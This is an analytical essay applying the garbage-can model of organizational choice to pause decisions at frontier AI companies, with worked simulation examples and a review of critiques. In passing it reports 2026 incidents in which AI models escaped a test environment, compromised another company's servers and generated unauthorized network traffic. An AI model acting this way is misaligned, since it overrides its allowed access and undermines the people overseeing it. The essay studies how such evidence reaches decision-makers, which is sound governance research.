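# The garbage-can model of organizational choice and pause decisions at frontier AI companies

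## Organized anarchy and the question of an AI company's pause

The garbage-can model is a theory of how organizations make decisions when their goals are unsettled, their members only partly understand how the work gets done, and the people taking part keep changing. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) developed it in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, largely from seven studies of universities. In their model, a decision comes about when problems, ready-made answers, people with time to spare and an occasion for deciding happen to meet, so different timing might have led to a different decision. They thought much of what happens in organizations poorly fits the textbook account, in which someone lists the alternatives, works out their consequences, weighs those against the goals and then chooses.

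Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make decisions to which this theory might apply. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In November, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), its rival Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January. Anyone who counts on such companies to stop in time has reason to ask what a pause depends on, which could be the strength of the evidence of danger, or also the timing of a board meeting or a launch, or who attended.

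No published study appears to apply the garbage-can model to a frontier AI company. *The bitter lesson versus the garbage*, an essay on AI, comes closest, but it invokes the model for organizations in general. Any application to an AI company's pause must therefore be inferred from research on other kinds of organizations and from what AI companies and reporters have disclosed.

### The 1972 proposal

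Scholars already viewed organizations as vehicles for solving well-defined problems or as structures in which people with conflicting aims bargain. Cohen and colleagues accepted that both views are often convenient, but added that people also use decisions to air a grievance or promote a favourite remedy. An organization therefore contains, in their phrase, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". Depending on what people bring to it, a meeting about a launch date can turn into an argument about staffing or computer security and end up deciding that instead.

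"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" defines an organized anarchy as an organization, or a single decision situation, with problematic preferences, unclear technology and fluid participation. Because the term can apply to a single decision situation, a company can run its payroll and data centres in good order and still be an organized anarchy when deciding whether to stop training a model.

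Problematic preferences are goals that are inconsistent or ill-defined, and that members often discover by acting. Anthropic's waiting period may be an example. In November 2026 the company introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributed the gap to investors and competition, and reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. A company that wants both caution and speed, but hasn't settled how much of one to give up for the other, discovers its preference when it has to pick a number. But a company with two clear goals and a considered compromise between them could also have chosen 14 days, so the example is consistent with problematic preferences but doesn't prove that Anthropic has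 them.

Unclear technology means that members do not understand how the organization's own processes produce their results. They rely on trial and error, lessons from past accidents and improvised fixes. "Technology" here means a way of working. A university has an unclear technology because nobody quite knows how teaching produces learning. OpenAI is a sharper example. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), its engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The traffic came from AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in the company's own training and testing.

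Fluid participation means that the people who attend to a decision change, often for reasons unrelated to it. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers off extending its models' abilities and onto safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This changed the participants, but managers ordered it for a purpose, and Cohen and colleagues meant something more haphazard. A closer example would be a head of security who misses a launch review because of an unrelated outage.

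Through this setting run four streams, which Cohen and colleagues treated as largely independent of one another:

- Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organization want attended to, from the state of the world to their own careers. At an AI company, an agent that breaks into another firm's servers during a test is a problem in this sense, and so is a researcher's worry about status.
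- A solution is an answer that someone already holds and seeks to attach to a problem. The 1972 example was the computer, which its makers did not invent on request to fix a payroll. An AI example is the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, under which a developer halts certain work each time a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then halt related work. The scheme was available before the incidents of 2026.
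- Participants are the people who might take part, each with limited time and other calls on it. OpenAI's researchers were participants when their concerns led the company to halt the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, an episode listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- A choice opportunity is an occasion on which an organization is expected to produce a decision. Signing a contract is one. At an AI company a board meeting, a launch review and the planned start of a training run all qualify.

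The garbage can of the title is a choice opportunity. People throw problems and solutions into it as they produce them, and the mixture depends on which other cans are available, how they are labeled and how soon someone empties them. Adding cans therefore changes decisions. UA.News reported that Amodei has proposed a law requiring a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. The usual occasion for an assessment is a commercial release. The law would create two regular occasions for raising a danger that might otherwise have had to wait for the launch.

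Cohen and colleagues wrote that a theory of organized anarchy describes part of almost any organization's activities, but never all of them. They found the properties of organized anarchy most conspicuous in public, educational and illegitimate organizations, and did not list profit-seeking companies. They thought that content, relevance and competence, as well as timing, help determine which problems and people end up at which decision. In their computer simulation of the theory, the organization made most of its choices without solving any problem. Glynn, Greve and Rao later observed, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, that people often invoke the theory but rarely study it, and that critics have called it a metaphor.

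Evidence of danger surely has some influence on whether an AI company pauses. The garbage-can model gives a reason to suspect that timing and attendance also have some influence, perhaps a good deal, and this modest claim is worth testing.

### What a company can pause

The list of companies in question is fairly short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with a published frontier safety policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such a policy names dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets out what the company commits to do about them. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as firms better known for other things, such as the chip maker NVIDIA.

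A pause is a deliberate halt to training, testing, internal use or release of a model. Newspapers, and at times the companies, fail to distinguish between these. KTVU reported that Amodei called "stopping or pausing AI development" "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announced Anthropic's delay. These positions are consistent because he was rejecting a halt to the whole field and announcing a halt to one training run.

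Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Smaller-scale research inside the company continued, according to UA.News. OpenAI's August pause applied to a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

Staff test models to find out whether they are dangerous, so a pause in testing cuts off evidence for the next decision. But the tests themselves can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios recounts in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

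Companies use models internally before any customer sees them. This carries its own risk because models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says of research settings in general. When OpenAI stopped work again in September 2026, it halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on restarting the two together. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much narrower, since the only internal use it bars is having a new model build its successors.

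Outsiders notice the public release, which a company can hold back while everything else continues. A company can also pause development while still planning a release. In August, OpenAI paused portions of its work on a model called Astra but said it would still release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, made all but inevitable by earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If they are right, a study of launch reviews alone would look for the influence of timing at the stage when the fewest choices remain.

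### Three accounts of a pause

On the evidence account, a company pauses because the signs of danger have crossed a threshold. This is the old picture of the organization as a solver of well-defined problems, and safety policies are meant to work this way. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an unusually pure version, in which the developer stops when its model fails evaluations and resumes work only after analysis and precautions. Stock exchanges do something similar when prices fall too fast, halting trading at a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule while people are calm.

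On the authority account, the company paused because someone with the power to stop the work wanted it stopped. This account comes from the view of organizations as places of conflict and bargaining, and research on less dramatic cases gives it some support. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organizations abandon AI systems or never develop them, lists a leader's sponsorship and a change in priorities among the influences. Evidence may well have moved the person in charge, but someone else with the same evidence would have carried on, and the same person might have stopped on weaker evidence.

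The garbage-can model explains a pause by timing. The streams might meet, for example, when a worrying test result reaches a meeting already on the calendar, someone there has been advocating a pause for months, and the colleague who would have objected is travelling. Everyone involved may be sincere and have excellent reasons, but the outcome still depends partly on coincidence.

Real pauses will mix the three. People have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they do so at a meeting with a date and a list of attendees. Plans for developing AI safely tend to pass over this step. One common plan is to use weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and to halt whenever the next model would be too dangerous. The forum post *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* observes that supporters of this plan typically leave unstated their assumption that the organization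 has practices good enough to make it actually halt.

### The timing test

The timing test is a way to distinguish between the accounts by holding the evidence fixed, changing only the dates and attendance, and checking whether the decision would have differed. If *D*(*e*, *t*, *a*) is the decision a company reaches on evidence *e* at date *t* with attendance *a*, the test compares *D*(*e*, *t*, *a*) with *D*(*e*, *t′*, *a′*).

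An evaluation might find on a Monday that a model can get out of its test environment. In one case, the launch review is on Thursday and the head of security attends. In another, the launch is two months away, no review is scheduled, and she is dealing with an outage. Timing made no difference if the company halts work in both cases, but it did if the company halts only in the first. The result could also fall in between, with the company stopping in both cases but a month later in the second, or holding back the release in one and the training in the other.

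An unchanged decision could reflect authority rather than evidence, because a chief executive determined to stop would stop on either date. Separating the two requires a second comparison, in which the people and dates stay the same and the evidence becomes weaker or stronger. If a change of attendance does alter the result, the explanation depends on why the person was there. Her presence supports the authority account if she attended because the rules gave her a veto, and the timing account if she attended because a trip fell through.

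Nobody can rerun a company's week, so in practice the test depends on signs that an outsider might observe. The best sign for the evidence account is a threshold stated beforehand, precise enough that a reader could tell whether the company had kept to it. Few such thresholds exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their commitment to put development on hold when safeguards prove insufficient; none scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. In its policy, xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outrunning safety (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*). Such a feeling can be a sound response to evidence, but it is hard to check against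 a document, so the other two accounts remain plausible.

If a company treats similar evidence differently on different dates, that points instead to timing or a change of mind at the top. Anthropic is not a clear case, because the evidence may not have been similar enough on the two dates. In August 2026 it said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. Three months later, a long time in a field moving this fast, it delayed its own pretraining, and Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The two statements concern different kinds of training, and more incidents across the industry came to light between them. Amodei explained that the company had raised its standard for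 the next generation of models. OpenAI's unauthorized traffic raises the same difficulty over a shorter interval, since the signals in May and July may have been much alike, but the engineers' understanding had changed.

If a remedy existed before the problem, this suggests that people already had a solution and then found a problem to attach it to. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, weeks before the July disclosures that made pauses a public subject, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). I would not put much weight on this timing alone, because prudent people also prepare remedies early, and Anthropic was responding to an existing worry that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. The timing is stronger evidence when the same people attach the same remedy to one unrelated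 problem after another, or when the remedy does little for the problem at hand.

The last sign, a result that depended on who attended, is the most telling and the hardest to see from outside. Some organizations try to prevent such results. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how controllers poll every station before a rocket launch, and a single "no-go" holds the launch, so the rules establish in advance who has a say. They propose that AI companies record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided before each consequential decision takes effect. With such records, an outsider could check who took part in a pause decision.

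## The 1972 simulation, step by step

In the verbal version of the garbage-can model, timing affects decisions, but the theory doesn't specify how much or by what route. Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to work out what happens when the four streams meet, and printed the program at the back of their paper. They chose the numbers themselves, so the results follow from their assumptions and are not observations of an organization.

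### The set-up

A run lasts 20 periods, which could stand for weeks or months. It has 10 participants, 10 choice opportunities ("choices" for short) and 20 problems. In each of the first ten periods, one choice opens and two problems appear. Nothing new arrives in the last ten, and the participants work on whatever remains.

The program counts effort in units of energy. Together the participants supply 5.5 units per period, but the program multiplies this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, so only 3.3 units count. The coefficient is a crude stand-in for the stream of solutions, since better solutions make the same effort go further. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that a constant coefficient amounts to a single solution that everybody uses in every decision. This is a serious omission because the program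 can't represent someone central to the verbal theory, such as an employee who has long favoured a pause and finally finds an incident to attach it to. Cohen and colleagues also tried a coefficient that varied between 0.1 and 1 and reported consistent results, but varying it only changes how far effort goes.

The participants can supply 66 effective units of energy over 20 periods. Each problem needs 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate one and 3.3 under a heavy one, so solving all twenty takes 22, 44 or 66 units. In principle the participants always have enough energy, though solving every problem under the heavy load would use all of it.

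Two further settings are the access structure, which determines which problems may be raised at which choices, and the decision structure, which determines which people may take part in which choices. Fioretti and Lomi give the examples of an access structure that keeps shop-floor problems away from the chief executive and a decision structure that admits only directors to the board. The simulation has three versions of each structure. Lower numbers mark more important problems, people and choices.

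| Version | Access structure | Decision structure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Every problem can go to every choice | Every participant can work on every choice |
| Hierarchical | Problems 1 and 2 can go to all ten choices, problems 3 and 4 to nine, and so on down to problems 19 and 20, which can go only to choice 10 | Participant 1 can work on all ten choices, participant 2 on nine, and so on down to participant 10, who can work only on choice 10 |
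| Specialized | Each problem can go to one choice, and each choice takes two problems | Each participant has one choice, and each choice has one participant |

The last setting is how much energy each participant has. Everyone may have 0.55 units per period, or the amount may range from 0.1 to 1.0, with the most important people having either the most or the least. Giving them the least represents senior people with many outside demands on their time.

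Three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three energy distributions make 81 kinds of organization. Cohen and colleagues ran each under four calendars, which combined two random orders of arrival for the choices with two for the problems, for 324 runs in all. Only those orders were random, so a given organization with a given calendar always produces the same result. Glynn and colleagues list this determinism among the criticisms of the model. "Chance" in the simulation means a coincidence of arrivals, as when a problem arrives just after the meeting that could have dealt with it.

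### Three rules

The energy a choice requires, *R*, is the sum of the requirements of all the problems currently attached to it. The effective energy spent on the choice, *E*, accumulates from one period to the next. When *E* ≥ *R*, the organization makes the choice and the program counts the attached problems as solved. The energy deficit is *R* − *E*.

Each participant works on one choice per period. The program picks the choice open to that person that is closest to a decision, meaning the one with the smallest deficit at the end of the previous period, not counting the person's own contribution.

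The program assigns problems by almost the same rule. In each period, it attaches each unsolved problem to at most one choice, the accessible one nearest to decision, without counting the problem's own requirement in the comparison. It doesn't rank problems by urgency, except to the extent that the access structure makes more choices accessible to some problems than to others.

The movement of problems between meetings can sensibly be read as people taking their worries to whichever meeting looks closest to a decision. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) compare the participants' rule to short-sighted adaptation, in which a person pursues the closest solution and ignores both the future and other people's intentions. They also observe that the 1972 paper does little to justify the rule, and they tested whether groups of people behave this way in a laboratory.

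Modeling Commons' *Garbage can model NL 6.04*, a reconstruction of the program, shows that a problem takes its energy requirement with it when it moves, but participants who move leave behind the effort they have already spent. A meeting can therefore build up effort over several periods, lose its problems, and still have more than enough effort to close.

### A launch review worked by hand

This simplified example isn't one of the 324 runs. A launch review opens in period 1 with two safety problems, each needing 2.2 units. Three people attend this review and nothing else. Each supplies 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 effective units per period, for a total of 0.99.

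| Period | Effort spent so far | Effort required | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.40 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 4.40 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 4.40 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 4.40 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 4.40 | none |

In period 5 the three people make the launch decision, with both safety problems solved.

Suppose a second review opens in period 3 with an empty agenda, and both problems may go to it. For each problem, the program compares the two reviews, leaving out that problem's own requirement. The launch review needs 2.2 units for the other problem and has 1.98, so it is 0.22 short. The second review has no problems, so it has no shortfall. Both problems therefore move to the second review. The launch review now requires no energy and has 1.98 units, so it closes in period 3 with neither problem solved.

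If the second review opens in period 4 instead, both problems stay at the launch review. By then the launch review has received 2.97 units of energy, more than the 2.2 the other problem requires, so it is closer to a decision than the second review. The launch decision comes in period 5, after the safety work.

This example applies the timing test on a small scale. The safety problems and the people at the launch review are the same in each version. Only the opening date of a different meeting changes, and moving it by one period determines whether the launch decision comes before or after the problems are solved.

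If the same three people are also allowed to attend the second review, they follow the problems that moved there and solve them in period 7. That is four periods after the launch decision, which may be too late to matter.

The exact dates depend on a detail of the program. The example follows the paper's stated rules, but in the printed program a new choice starts with a requirement of 1.1 units, as if a light problem were already there. This makes the second review less attractive when it opens. In that version, both problems move if it opens in period 2 but stay where they are if it opens in period 3. The mechanism is the same, but the critical date comes one period earlier.

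### Resolution, oversight and flight

The first version of the example ends in a decision by resolution, meaning that the choice is made after enough effort has gone into the attached problems to solve them. Most accounts of decision-making assume that decisions are made this way.

In a decision by flight, people can make a choice because its problems have moved, unsolved, to another choice. The launch review in the second version closes this way. In practice, the people at the review might agree that two awkward questions belong with a new committee, and then find that nothing prevents a decision.

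If the launch review had opened while both problems were attached to a different review, the three people would have settled it immediately. A quick decision made while the relevant problems are attached elsewhere is called a decision by oversight, where "oversight" means failing to notice rather than supervision.

An outsider who saw only the final meeting couldn't tell flight from oversight, because in both cases no safety problem is on the agenda. The minutes of earlier meetings would show the difference, because after a flight they would record that someone had raised the problem.

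Some choices mix the styles, for example when one problem moves to another choice and the participants solve the one that remains. Cohen and colleagues count these as resolution, which they acknowledge slightly exaggerates how common resolution is. Under this rule, a launch review that dealt with a minor fault after a dangerous one had moved elsewhere would count as resolution.

Problem latency is the time a recognized problem spends unattached to any choice opportunity. Suppose an engineer reports that a model can escape its test environment, and everyone accepts the report, but it falls outside the agenda of every scheduled meeting. Nobody argues about such a problem at meetings, so an organization with high latency can look calm.

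### How often the choices solved problems

The simulated organization was good at reaching decisions but bad at solving problems. On average, a run ended with 1.0 of the 10 choices unmade and 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Of the choices the organization made, 40% resolved problems, and the rest were made by flight or oversight.

The access structure made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of choices that resolved problems.

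| Load | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38 | 61 | 65 | 55 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 60 | 30 |
| Heavy | 35 | 23 | 50 | 36 |
| All | 26 | 37 | 58 | 40 |

Specialized access does best because each problem can attach to only one choice, which rules out flight to another. Under open access every problem can move, and the problems tend to move together. Knudsen and colleagues note that they would "mass-migrate" to whichever choice is closest to a decision, and Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, found the simulation's agents moving in lockstep. Participants tend to follow the problems, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that they would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without result.

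Decision-making generally got worse as the load increased, though not steadily on every measure. The share of choices made by flight or oversight rose from 45% under a light load to 70% under a moderate one, then fell to 64% under a heavy one. The time that choices stayed open rose steadily, from about two periods per choice under a light load to more than four and a half under a heavy one.

These averages don't show an abrupt change in one kind of organization. Cohen and colleagues used the simulation to compare rich and poor colleges in good and bad times, and they represented a small, rich college by open access, open decisions and important people with more energy. Every choice in that college resolved problems under a light load, but none did under a moderate load with nothing else changed. This is probably because participants supply 3.3 units of work per period. The two new problems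 that arrive each period require 2.2 units under the light load, so participants can clear them as they arrive, but 4.4 under the moderate load, so participants fall behind from the start.

If an AI company's safety process worked at all like this, promptly handling every problem in a quiet year would be poor evidence of how it would cope in a year when each problem took twice the effort. This inference comes from a very stylized simulation of a college, but it is a reason to look at a company's workload as well as its procedures.

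### Important choices and important problems

In the simulation, organizations took less care over important choices than over unimportant ones. Where access or decisions were hierarchical, 86% of early important choices were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of early unimportant ones. Among choices that opened late, the gap was small, at 65% against 60%. Cohen and colleagues connect this result with the observation that important choices in complex organizations often seem to "just happen".

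The rules explain much of this. Under hierarchical access, only problems 1 and 2 can go to choice 1. If that choice opens early, there is a fair chance that neither problem has appeared yet, in which case the organization decides at once, with no problems attached to the choice. Under a hierarchical decision structure, only participant 1 can work on choice 1. If important people have little time, that participant supplies 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 effective units per period, or at most 1.2 over a whole run. This is enough for one light problem but not for a moderate one. In such an organization, the most important choice can close under a moderate or heavy load only if its problems move to other choices or never arrive.

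A chief executive who alone may halt a training run, but has only an hour a month to think about it, would be in a similar position. In the model, it would help to give that person more time or let other people share the decision. Better evidence would not help, because the problem is a lack of attention.

The organization also left some choices unmade. When its access or decision structure was hierarchical, the share left unmade was 14% for the three most important choices, 12% for the three least important, and only 5% for those in between.

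Important problems were somewhat more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, which is evidence against reading the model as pure chance. This advantage depended on when the problems arrived. The table gives the percentage solved under hierarchical access, the only version in which some problems count as more important than others.

| Problem | Arrived early | Arrived late |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 46 | 44 |
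| Unimportant | 48 | 25 |

Importance made no real difference for problems that arrived early, but late problems did much better if they were important. Cohen and colleagues describe a queue that forms without anyone designing it, with late and unimportant problems at the back.

In the simulation, a problem's importance means only that it may go to more choices. Every problem in a run needs the same amount of energy, and the program doesn't measure the harm of leaving one unsolved. It could represent a model that could help build a biological weapon and a dispute over office space identically. The simulation therefore can't test the evidence account of a pause. It does suggest that grave evidence might influence a decision by getting a problem into more meetings, but whether that happens depends on a company's actual access rules.

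### Solving problems, waiting and delay

A well-designed organization would presumably solve problems quickly, with few problems left waiting and few disputes in meetings. Cohen and colleagues tracked three quantities to see how close the simulated organizations came to this. Problem activity is the total time that unsolved problems spend attached to choices, which they treat as a rough measure of the potential for conflict. Latency is the total time that recognized problems spend not attached to any choice, and decision time is the total time that choices stay open.

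Dividing up access, so that particular problems belonged to particular choices, tended to reduce activity, but it increased latency and, in most cases, decision time. Dividing up the decisions among participants tended to reduce latency but increase activity and decision time. Five of the simulated colleges illustrate the range. The last three columns count periods, summed over all problems or all choices in a run.

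| Access, decisions and load | Choices that resolved problems | Problem activity | Latency | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open, light | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, open, moderate | 0% | 310 | 0 | 20 |
| Hierarchical, hierarchical, moderate | 38% | 210 | 25 | 31 |
| Specialized, specialized, moderate | 54% | 158 | 127 | 83 |
| Specialized, open, light | 68% | 0 | 154 | 0 |

The three moderate-load rows show the trade-off most clearly, although they also differ in how energy is divided among participants. As the rules narrow, the organization resolves problems in more of its choices, but problems wait longer to be attached to a choice and decisions take longer. In the open organization, problems never wait, but none are solved. Its activity of 310 is the total for twenty problems that all stay attached and unsolved from arrival to the end of the run.

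Cohen and colleagues wrote that they never observed quick solving produce both low activity and low latency. The first row, taken from their own table, appears to be an exception. That result required a light load and complete freedom of movement, so an organization with more work than it can handle has little reason to expect it.

In the last row, each problem could go to exactly one choice, and the organization made every choice in the period it opened. Problems that had arrived by then were solved, but any that arrived later stayed latent for the rest of the run. On average, a problem was latent for almost eight periods, even though the organization had no visible conflict or delay. An AI company that sent security flaws only to the pre-launch review would have the same weakness with flaws discovered after the review.

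A real committee usually meets again, but the simulation opens each choice only once, so it overstates how long a late problem must wait. A company can also call an emergency meeting when something serious happens. In the 1972 program, the calendar is fixed before the run begins, and no problem, however serious, can open a choice. The simulation therefore exaggerates the effect of timing. To judge how much timing matters in a real company, one would need to know how easily bad news can bring a meeting forward.

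### When a choice is made, and which way it goes

The simulation records when the organization makes a choice and what happens to the attached problems, but not whether the answer was "stop" or "go". In the launch example, it therefore doesn't show that a review with no safety problems left will approve the launch. The three people could equally have turned the launch down because of its cost.

A company can pause in any of the three styles. Executives might halt a training run after working through the evidence of danger, which would be resolution. If they halted it at a budget meeting while the safety problems were attached to some other committee, that would be a pause by oversight. The 12.3 unsolved problems imply that a garbage-can company's pauses, like its launches, would often leave the dangers unsolved, but they don't imply that it would pause too rarely.

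When the organization never makes a choice, the outcome depends on the default. A deadlocked review blocks a release that needs approval, but allows training to continue if stopping it requires an order.

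## Rebuilt simulations and the dispute over them

The 1972 paper became famous, but its simulation drew little attention for almost thirty years. In 2001, Bendor and colleagues reran the program, found that its people and problems behaved quite unlike those in the theory, and called the simulation and the theory incompatible. They also thought that many of the original faults had grown worse in the later work that March and Olsen built on the model.

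Bendor and colleagues found fault with both the verbal theory of the garbage-can model and its computer program. Anyone using the model to predict a pause at an AI company has to derive the prediction from one or the other.

### A theory that fits every outcome

They complained that the verbal theory labels things without explaining them. Many applications, they wrote, "do little more than describe some parts of an organization as garbage cans" (quoted by Mucciaroni in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*). Calling a launch review a garbage can, for example, doesn't explain why the launch went ahead.

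Mucciaroni adds that nobody could refute the model as a whole. He is discussing the version that the political scientist John Kingdon applied to the US federal government, in which an issue reaches the agenda when officials recognize a problem, a solution is available and the political climate is right. A counterexample is hard to imagine because an agenda consists, by definition, of conditions that decision-makers regard as problems, and an issue can't get onto it unless the people in power allow it. A garbage-can account of an AI company's pause can have the same flaw. In practically every pause, someone noticed a danger, a way of pausing was available and the leadership was willing, so an account that says only this doesn't explain why a particular pause happened.

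Mucciaroni's remedy is to sort problems, solutions and political conditions into kinds, then predict which kinds will reach the agenda under which conditions. For an AI company, one testable prediction might be that incidents discovered in the two weeks before a scheduled launch review lead to a halt more often than equally serious ones discovered in the two weeks after.

### Moving as one block

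Knudsen and colleagues point out that the program makes definite predictions from definite rules, so it can at least be refuted. But Bendor and colleagues found that its agents move in lockstep, because all the participants compare the same choices using nearly the same numbers. If every participant may go to any choice, they all tend to pick the same one, and so do the problems, which largely removes the chance meetings described in the verbal theory. Fioretti and Lomi, who set out these criticisms in detail, observe that participants and problems end up acting "as if they were one single agent".

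In the launch example, when the three people are allowed to attend both reviews, they and both safety problems move from the launch review to the second review in period 3. The 1.98 units of effort left over from earlier periods are then enough to close the launch review, even though no people or problems remain there.

The program can produce decisions made by nobody, which is absurd for a theory of how people decide. It also distorts decisions by flight. In the verbal theory, the departure of one difficult problem may let people solve the rest or may still leave them stuck. In the program, all the problems leave at once, so flight always allows the choice to be made. Besides the faults Bendor and colleagues criticize, the program also lacks a stream of solutions, which it reduces to a single constant.

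The lockstep casts the most doubt on the 1972 results for open access, because specialized access prevents migration as a block.

Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, rebuilt the simulation so that a viewer could watch its steps, and reached a similar conclusion. Earlier studies had assumed that under an open structure problems and people keep forming new combinations, and that decisions depend on timing. Inamizu found that the decision-makers there, and occasionally the problems, move together and the combinations stay the same. Decisions depended on timing under the hierarchical structure instead. If this is right, timing is a more serious concern for AI companies than the lockstep criticism alone suggests, because companies are hierarchies in which some people and problems can reach far more meetings than others.

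The launch example has an open structure, and the same people keep working on the same problems, as Inamizu's result implies. But the date of the launch decision still depends on when the second review opens.

Inamizu also showed the simulation to a manager at a firm and concluded that the collective movement occurs at that firm too. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one manager recognizing a pattern that had just been demonstrated. For the hierarchical pattern, Inamizu relied on a 1976 case study by March and Romelaer.

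Inamizu later converted the original code to Excel and described the questions this raised in a paper subtitled "Mysteries in the Original Simulation Model". The Computational Model Library's *Garbage can model Excel reconstruction* reports unstable behavior under a heavy load when both access and decisions are open. This instability may be related to an odd result from 1972, in which choices under open access resolved problems more often under a heavy load than under a moderate one. That result is therefore a poor basis for inferring that an overworked company starts solving its problems again once the work gets heavy enough.

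### Olsen's reply

Olsen (2001) answered the critics for the original side in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*. He wrote that their plan to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit and rested on a narrow idea of what counts as valuable political science. In his view, this cut them off from old questions about the limits of explaining politics in terms of means and ends. Fioretti and Lomi report that he also defended the block movement as a deliberate way to convey that people keep meeting the same problems without solving them.

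The first argument partly answers the charge of looseness. A theory can be useful without making predictions, and this one might lead an investigator to check who attended a meeting and what else was on their minds. But the theory doesn't help someone who needs to know beforehand whether a company will pause.

The second argument concedes too much. The 1972 paper presented these repeated encounters as a result of the simulation, but they cannot be a result if its designers wrote them into the rules. Fioretti and Lomi make the same objection. Neither argument deals with the constant solution or with decisions made by nobody.

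The sociologist John Meyer judged the critics more harshly, in a passage quoted by Healy (2010) in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review*. He thought that Bendor and colleagues attacked the simulation because they couldn't effectively attack the original paper's central imagery. The defects in the code are real whatever the critics' motives, but Meyer has a point, because the paper's influence came mostly from its imagery. The many studies that use the garbage can as an interpretation don't need the simulation, though without it they can't cite its numbers as support.

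### Four kinds of agent on a grid

Fioretti and Lomi took the technical criticisms seriously and tested whether a program closer to the verbal theory would reproduce the 1972 conclusions. In their version, participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are four separate kinds of agent that wander at random over a grid. The grid's opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Participants have an ability, solutions an efficiency and problems a difficulty.

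What happens depends on which agents share a square:

- If a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet with no problem present, they make a decision by oversight.
- If there is also a problem, they make a decision by resolution, provided that the participants' ability, weighted by the efficiency of the solution, exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Several participants can combine their abilities, and several problems add up.
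- If the participants' ability falls short, the decision is blocked and the agents are stuck until another opportunity carries a problem away. This is a flight. The people left behind may then be able to decide, or they may still be stuck.

In the main runs, every participant had an ability of 1, every solution an efficiency of 1 and every problem a difficulty of 1.5. It therefore takes two people to solve one problem. Two people facing two problems have a combined ability of 2 against a combined difficulty of 3, so they have to wait for one of the problems to leave.

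Each of these runs lasted 200 steps, with 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems. Fioretti and Lomi averaged the results over 100 runs. They used a higher proportion of problems than the 1972 simulation had, to give decisions by resolution a better chance. They then checked eight conclusions they drew from the original paper.

| Conclusion from 1972 | Result in the rebuild |
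|---|---|
| Organizations make most decisions by oversight, and few decisions solve problems | Confirmed |
| An organization's efficiency depends on how difficult its problems are | Confirmed |
| Some problems stay unsolved for a long time, whatever the structure | Confirmed |
| Participants keep facing the same problems | Confirmed |
| The most important opportunities are the least likely to solve problems | Confirmed |
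| The opportunities left unused tend to be the most and the least important | Not confirmed |
| Organizations solve the most important problems first | Not confirmed |
| Hierarchical and specialized structures have effects that nobody can isolate from one another | Not confirmed |

The failure of the seventh conclusion matters most for AI companies. The advantage that important problems had in the 1972 program now looks like a product of that program's rules. A grave danger might still get priority at a real company, but the simulations don't give a stable reason to expect it.

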